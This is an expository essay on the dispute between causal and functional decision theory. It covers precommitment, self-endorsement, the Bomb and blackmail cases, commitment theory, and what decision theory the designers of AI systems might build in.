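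The objection concerns a deterministic coin, such as one that counts as heads if a certain distant digit of π is even. If the digit is odd, heads was never possible. An agent who knows the digit is odd gives heads no weight when evaluating either acts or dispositions, so Global CDT recommends that she adopt a disposition to refuse.

But someone who has not yet worked out the digit should still give heads a probability of about one half. For her, adopting a disposition to pay is worth $4,950, just as with an ordinary coin. Oesterheld makes a similar point about a coin that has already landed: committing still pays as long as you don't know the result. The objection therefore applies only if the agent adopts her policy after learning how the coin fell. A general rule she adopted earlier can cover this problem even if she did not foresee it. A deterministic coin does raise a difficulty, because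 an agent that is very good at calculation might have known the digit before it considered what policy to adopt.

### Choosing what to build

The designer of a new AI system can usually act before anyone has examined the system. Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to CDT, said he would not build AI systems that consistently take the acts CDT recommends, and he did not think the other CDT supporters he knew would advocate building them either. He compared R_CDT with a rival criterion, R_UDT, on which an act is rational only if the best lifelong decision procedure would have chosen it. Both seemed to him to recommend building a system that one-boxes even when the boxes are transparent and it can see the million. If rival criteria generally agree about design, people who build AI systems have little need to find out which is true.

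Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, had already pointed out that a CDT agent deciding what to program into an AI system would choose Son-of-CDT, which isn't UDT. Garfinkel later became less sure how far the theories agree. He still thought they all favour building one-boxers, and that someone building twins should make them cooperate with each other. But he allowed that the theories might diverge in other cases of acausal cooperation, where the agents cannot affect each other.

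A single designer who programs both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma causes both moves, so she can make both players cooperate whether she accepts CDT or FDT. The theories diverge when two designers who reason alike each program one player, without contact. Each designer is then in the position of the copied agent at t=3. CDT recommends that each build a defector, and FDT recommends that each build a cooperator.

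Yudkowsky expects agents with a logical decision theory to exploit both CDT agents and whatever CDT agents build. His example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If a CDT agent proposes the split and knows that the other player will reject anything under $9.99, it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. Yudkowsky argues that the other player would treat the CDT agent's successors the same way. The CDT agent would believe that it could not change this by building a different successor, so it would build one that gives in.

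Cohen objected that it is unclear who counts as a successor. Some human beings have followed CDT already, so an agent that exploited everyone who came into existence after a CDT agent would exploit everybody. Linda Linsefors added that the exploiter would have to know the successor's history, which the successor could try to hide. Cohen also thought the first extremely powerful system could prevent anyone from building a rival able to exploit it. These replies make the exploitation less certain, but they depend on what other agents will know and be able to do, which a designer may be unable to check.

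Yudkowsky thought a CDT agent could plausibly carry out a limited first task if it considered only things near in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every domain, and could not freely modify itself. But he wanted its designers to understand logical decision theory so that they would know which restrictions the agent needed.

MacAskill makes a weaker claim about design than Garfinkel does. He expects the best code for an AI system to be "far messier" than any of the theories, so designers may never face a pure choice between Son-of-CDT and FDT. Training can also change a system's attitudes to decision theory without anyone choosing a theory for it. In an initial experiment described in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, reinforcement learning, or training by reward, made the language model Kimi K2.6 more sympathetic to CDT,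 even in abstract discussion. The size of this effect in more realistic training has not yet been measured.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that programmers cannot leave decision theory for an AI system to sort out, because a system that begins with something like CDT will not reliably rewrite itself into something better. Bensinger has since said that MIRI's main worry was never that somebody would build CDT into an AI system. He said the strange behaviour that CDT and EDT recommend suggested that researchers misunderstood something basic about decision-making, and that clearing this up might help them understand how optimization works. He was content for good reasoning to arise in an AI system without anyone explicitly programming it in, provided the system was safe and reliable. Garfinkel doubted that the philosophical debate would do much to help researchers understand optimization. He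 pointed out that learning that hedonistic utilitarianism was true would tell us little about the computer science of decision-making, and he expected the same of learning which criterion of rational choice was correct.

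## Whether a theory of rational choice must endorse its own use

A CDT agent that could rewrite itself would make itself stop following CDT in many future problems. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, because they expect the correct theory to recommend its own use. Causal decision theorists reply that a criterion of rational choice can be correct even if people would do better not to follow it.

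### The arguments from precommitment and self-endorsement

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when both boxes are full. An agent who sees the million would be $1,000 richer for taking both boxes, as CDT and EDT recommend, but FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. The problem has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, with the million in place of the rescue and the $1,000 in place of the driver's fee.

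CDT and EDT agents who heard about this problem in advance would bind themselves to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to predictably behave as if you had. An FDT agent does what she would have bound herself to do, so she doesn't need the foresight that binding takes or the money it may cost.

They also use precommitment to answer causal decision theorists' old argument that one-boxing is like giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. In both cases, the argument goes, the agent gives up something she wants for evidence of a good outcome that she does nothing to bring about. But suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding contracts, one to one-box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would sign the first and refuse the second,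 so the two problems must differ in some way that matters even to her. This doesn't settle whether the difference still matters after the prediction, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The general form of the argument is that a theory of rational choice must endorse its own use. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a decision procedure "rational" only if the best theory of action endorses it, which rules out CDT. Some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and the philosopher James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may plan one thing and later do another.

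### Why a criterion might advise against its own use

Garfinkel pointed out that moral philosophers usually treat self-effacement as a weak reason to reject a theory. Few people conclude that utilitarianism is false merely because utilitarian calculation takes time and effort and makes others distrustful. He saw no reason to hold theories of rational choice to a stricter standard.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that it can be rational to turn yourself into almost anything if someone powerful rewards you for it. If a predictor gives millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief may be worthwhile, but it would still be false. Likewise, the benefit of becoming a one-boxer does not by itself make one-boxing rational. Carlsmith allows that defenders of self-endorsement could narrow their claim by counting only changes that are beneficial in a wide range of problems,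 or only those that are beneficial in fair problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to fair problems. FDT needs this restriction as much as CDT does, since an FDT agent would turn itself into a CDT agent if someone paid it enough. But fairness is hard to define even when rewards depend only on behaviour. In one example, someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think that in the proper comparison, the CDT agent would be punished for acting as a copy of itself does, but they have no general method for adapting problems to different agents in this way.

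Carlsmith rejects CDT for a reason that doesn't depend on whether CDT endorses its own use. If a deterministic program plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect copy that receives identical inputs, both must make the same choice, so Carlsmith thinks it makes no sense for the program to weigh what it would gain by defecting while its copy cooperates. He thinks this argument is equally good before and after the program is copied. A causal decision theorist can still reply that the program has no effect on its copy, but she cannot dismiss the argument as one about which kind of agent it is best to become.

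### The output of an algorithm as a focal point

MacAskill separated criteria from procedures so that the value of a procedure would not settle whether an act is rational. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski replied that separating them clarifies the argument for FDT but does not block it. FDT's supporters deliberately connect the two, because they think the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best acts. Global CDT's double verdict is a defect by this standard. Demski said CDT and EDT clearly fail it, but left open whether FDT fully meets it and whether other theories might too.

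A causal decision theorist can deny that the levels must agree. Demski also made a reply that doesn't depend on whether they must. If a global theory can assess anything, it can assess the output of an algorithm given certain inputs. If "one box" is the best output in Newcomb's problem, global CDT already contains FDT's verdict, alongside its own verdict that two-boxing is the right act. This reply also avoids MacAskill's point that nobody could run FDT all the time, because the question is only what the algorithm should output in one situation.

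Whether Global CDT gives this verdict depends on what else changes when we suppose a different output. If we change only the physical event of the agent's brain arriving at "one box", the predictor's earlier forecast stays the same and two-boxing is still the better choice. Demski's reply therefore holds only if intervening on the algorithm's output also affects a predictor who runs the same algorithm. This relation is called subjunctive dependence, and ordinary causal effects don't include it.

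Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant, FDT′, that seems to avoid the difficulty but meets it again. An FDT′ agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, instead of what would happen if her own function had a different output. She works out how well she would do with each function on a list and imitates the best. This seems to involve no logical impossibility, since she could have used another function. But her actual function, *d*, is the one that searches the list, and it is not on the list. The predictor's forecast was about *d*, so to see any benefit from one-boxing, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* does so as if *d* behaved like the function she is considering. She is then again supposing that *d* has an output it does not have.

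A commenter on MacAskill's post proposed a version that uses only causal effects. The proposal is to imagine someone building the agent before the prediction, and to call an act right if the agent that CDT recommends building would take it. This makes one-boxing right without supposing anything impossible. But it judges the agent's act by a choice somebody else would have made earlier, and a causal decision theorist will ask why that choice should determine what is rational now.

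### Theories that judge an act by the disposition behind it

Several philosophers had already proposed theories that judge an act by the value of the disposition or plan it follows from. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) defends the general idea by comparing decision theory to a drug trial, which measures how an outcome depends on whatever the experimenters vary. In Newcomb's problem, measuring the causal effect of varying the act favours two-boxing, while measuring the causal effect of varying the agent's decision theory before the prediction favours theories that recommend one-boxing.

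Greene prefers to vary the theory that agents follow. Bad luck and false beliefs can keep people from their goals, but it seems odd that being rational should hinder them further. He therefore imagines agents with accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power, and excludes cases where someone rewards or punishes them for the theory itself. The comparison makes the dispute clearer, but it won't persuade someone who thinks rationality is a property of acts, since she will vary the acts instead.

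The theories Greene discusses differ over when to evaluate a plan. David Gauthier proposed, in effect, that an agent should carry out an act if, at some earlier time, following a plan that included the act maximised expected utility. He did not say which earlier time to use, even though the best plan changes once the predictor has made her forecast. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" evaluates her plan as of the time she actually resolved to follow it. But if she first hears of the predictor when standing in front of the boxes, she has made no resolution and will two-box.

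Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* replaces actual resolutions with hypothetical ones. The agent follows the strategy she would have chosen for all possible problems using her initial credences, the probabilities she would assign before having any evidence. Greene objects that an agent without evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has happened yet. If she evaluates strategies by their causal effects, she should choose one-boxing only if the chance that she is early enough to influence a near-perfect predictor is above about 0.1%. It is hard to say what that chance is without evidence about the date. She could evaluate strategies evidentially instead, but then she would refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

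Greene suggests FDT might solve this problem, because it relies on logical relations rather than time. His own causal approach doesn't go as far as FDT, which recommends one-boxing even if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. The agent's decision theory cannot have influenced such a forecast, and Greene says an experiment on this case would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality.

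### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a case, Bomb, in which following FDT looks disastrous. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note predicting that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

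CDT and EDT recommend that she pay the $100. FDT recommends that she take Left, even though she will burn, because if her decision function output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb.

The story leaves unclear what the simulation saw. One commenter pointed out that if it saw no bomb, it would take Left. An agent who sees a bomb could then infer that the predictor had made a mistake, and even UDT would recommend taking Right. The case works as MacAskill intended if the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

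MacAskill says that FDT violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that an agent who is certain what each option will bring her should choose the best one. Garfinkel defends a similar principle, *Don't Make Things Worse*, which says that it is not rational to take a decision that will definitely make things worse. Bensinger objects that CDT itself implies that following this principle as a general policy makes things worse. Garfinkel replies that this is another case of self-effacement. He thinks no criterion can both satisfy the principle and avoid being self-effacing, and he would tentatively drop the second requirement.

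Demski defends taking Left by calculating from the prior, before the agent knows whether there is a bomb. Writing D for the amount, in dollars, that the agent would pay to avoid burning to death, the two policies compare as follows:

| What the agent does if she sees a bomb | Predictor is right (probability 1 − 10⁻²⁴) | Predictor is wrong (probability 10⁻²⁴) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | No bomb, so she takes Left for free | Bomb, so she burns to death | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
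| Takes Right | Bomb, so she pays $100 | No bomb, so she takes Left for free | Almost exactly $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy if D is less than 10²⁶ dollars. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in Parfit's Hitchhiker, the policy's expected cost is 10⁻¹⁸ dollars.

Demski compares someone who objects to this policy after seeing the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. Demski also thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, so that we can judge a theory by how its followers do overall. In game-theoretic terms, UDT recommends the best strategy for the whole game and drops the usual requirement that it also be the best from every later point.

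Critics can accept the calculation and still find it irrelevant. Unlike a gambler who cannot take back his stake after the dice have fallen, the agent can still take Right. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same argument about blackmail. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain that nothing similar will ever happen to her again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who refuse. Schwarz answers that the blackmailer has already threatened her, so she can no longer avoid the threat. He calls FDT's recommendation insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

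Bomb may be persuasive partly because the outcome is horrifying. One commenter noted that most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, even though no predictor is involved, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Under FDT, the agent would then pay $1,000 when she could have paid $100, which is less shocking but still violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

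Paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, as several commenters pointed out, because the agent already knows that she is safe. Anyone who thinks it rational to pay must therefore give up the principle or find an exception to it. A causal decision theorist can consistently keep the principle and refuse to pay. More people are willing to pay the driver than to take Left. This may be because the agent in the city is alive as a result of being someone who pays, whereas the agent who burns has gained nothing from being someone who takes Left. FDT ignores this difference because it compares policies by how they do across all the ways the prediction could have turned out.

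Carlsmith doesn't think violations of Guaranteed Payoffs are decisive, but he asks which earlier state of knowledge an agent should use to evaluate her policy. She could go back to last week, to her childhood, or to a point when she knew nothing. There may never have been a time when she knew about the predictor but not about the bomb. Meacham's initial credences raise the same difficulty.

### Who does better

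Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. Among people actually facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do better. FDT agents can do better overall if we also count the threats they avoid, as an engineer designing an agent would want to. But FDT considers more than the effects of the agent's own disposition. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would still rather exist than not. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. He ends up worse off than a CDT agent in his position.

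For a world like ours, Schwarz would design a CDT agent that cares about others. A prisoner who minds her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent, and someone too proud to pay will deter blackmailers. These choices are rational by CDT's standard because of what the agents value. Such agents would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that such problems almost never arise in worlds like ours. This claim is more plausible for people than for software that others can copy and run.

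### Keeping the behaviour without calling it rational

In June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who leans towards CDT, again used Bomb against FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, and argued that the theory has almost no content. Unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's algorithm, FDT depends on how one function's output would change if a different function had an output that is logically impossible for it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about how it would change. If FDT relied on statistical correlation instead, it would advise against smoking in the smoking lesion problem, as EDT does.

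Bentham's Bulldog also describes a predictor who checks for a gene that nearly always accompanies two-boxing, and another who simulates the agent. Their forecasts always match, even when they are wrong. FDT recommends two-boxing when the forecast comes from the gene and one-boxing when it comes from the simulation, although the method seems irrelevant if the forecasts never differ. A supporter of FDT can reply that the forecasts would have differed if the agent's function had given another output, because the simulation would have changed and the gene would not. When CDT supposes a different act, it also separates things that always go together. But this reply assumes that we can say what would have changed, which Bentham's Bulldog denies.

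Commitment theory, proposed in July, is an attempt to get past the deadlock by giving up the claim that taking Left is rational. Under this theory, people make one "great commitment", to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver in the city. She thinks that paying is irrational, but that she is now the kind of person who pays. In Bomb, she takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. Commitment theory is then about how we should bind our future selves to act irrationally, and the question of which acts are rational is left to decision theory. Its author offers commitment theory as a way to make FDT's advice easier to accept, but thinks that FDT's supporters are closer to the truth and that a full justification can't avoid metaphysics.

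Commitment theory, like Global CDT, holds that the act is irrational but the disposition behind it is worth having. However, it recommends a single rule, while Global CDT assesses each disposition separately. On commitment theory, a theory of rational choice also need not endorse its own use, since CDT can remain the true account of rational acts after people have stopped following it.

According to the proposal, making the great commitment is good by definition. But that is true only of *having made* any commitment that would have been good to make. Adopting the commitment after the prediction does no good, just as adopting a one-boxing disposition then does no good. If the predictor in Bomb died before the agent made the commitment, she has no reason under CDT to include such cases in it. To include them, she would need a reason to act on a policy that would have been good earlier but that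 she adopted too late to benefit from, and commitment theory does not provide one.
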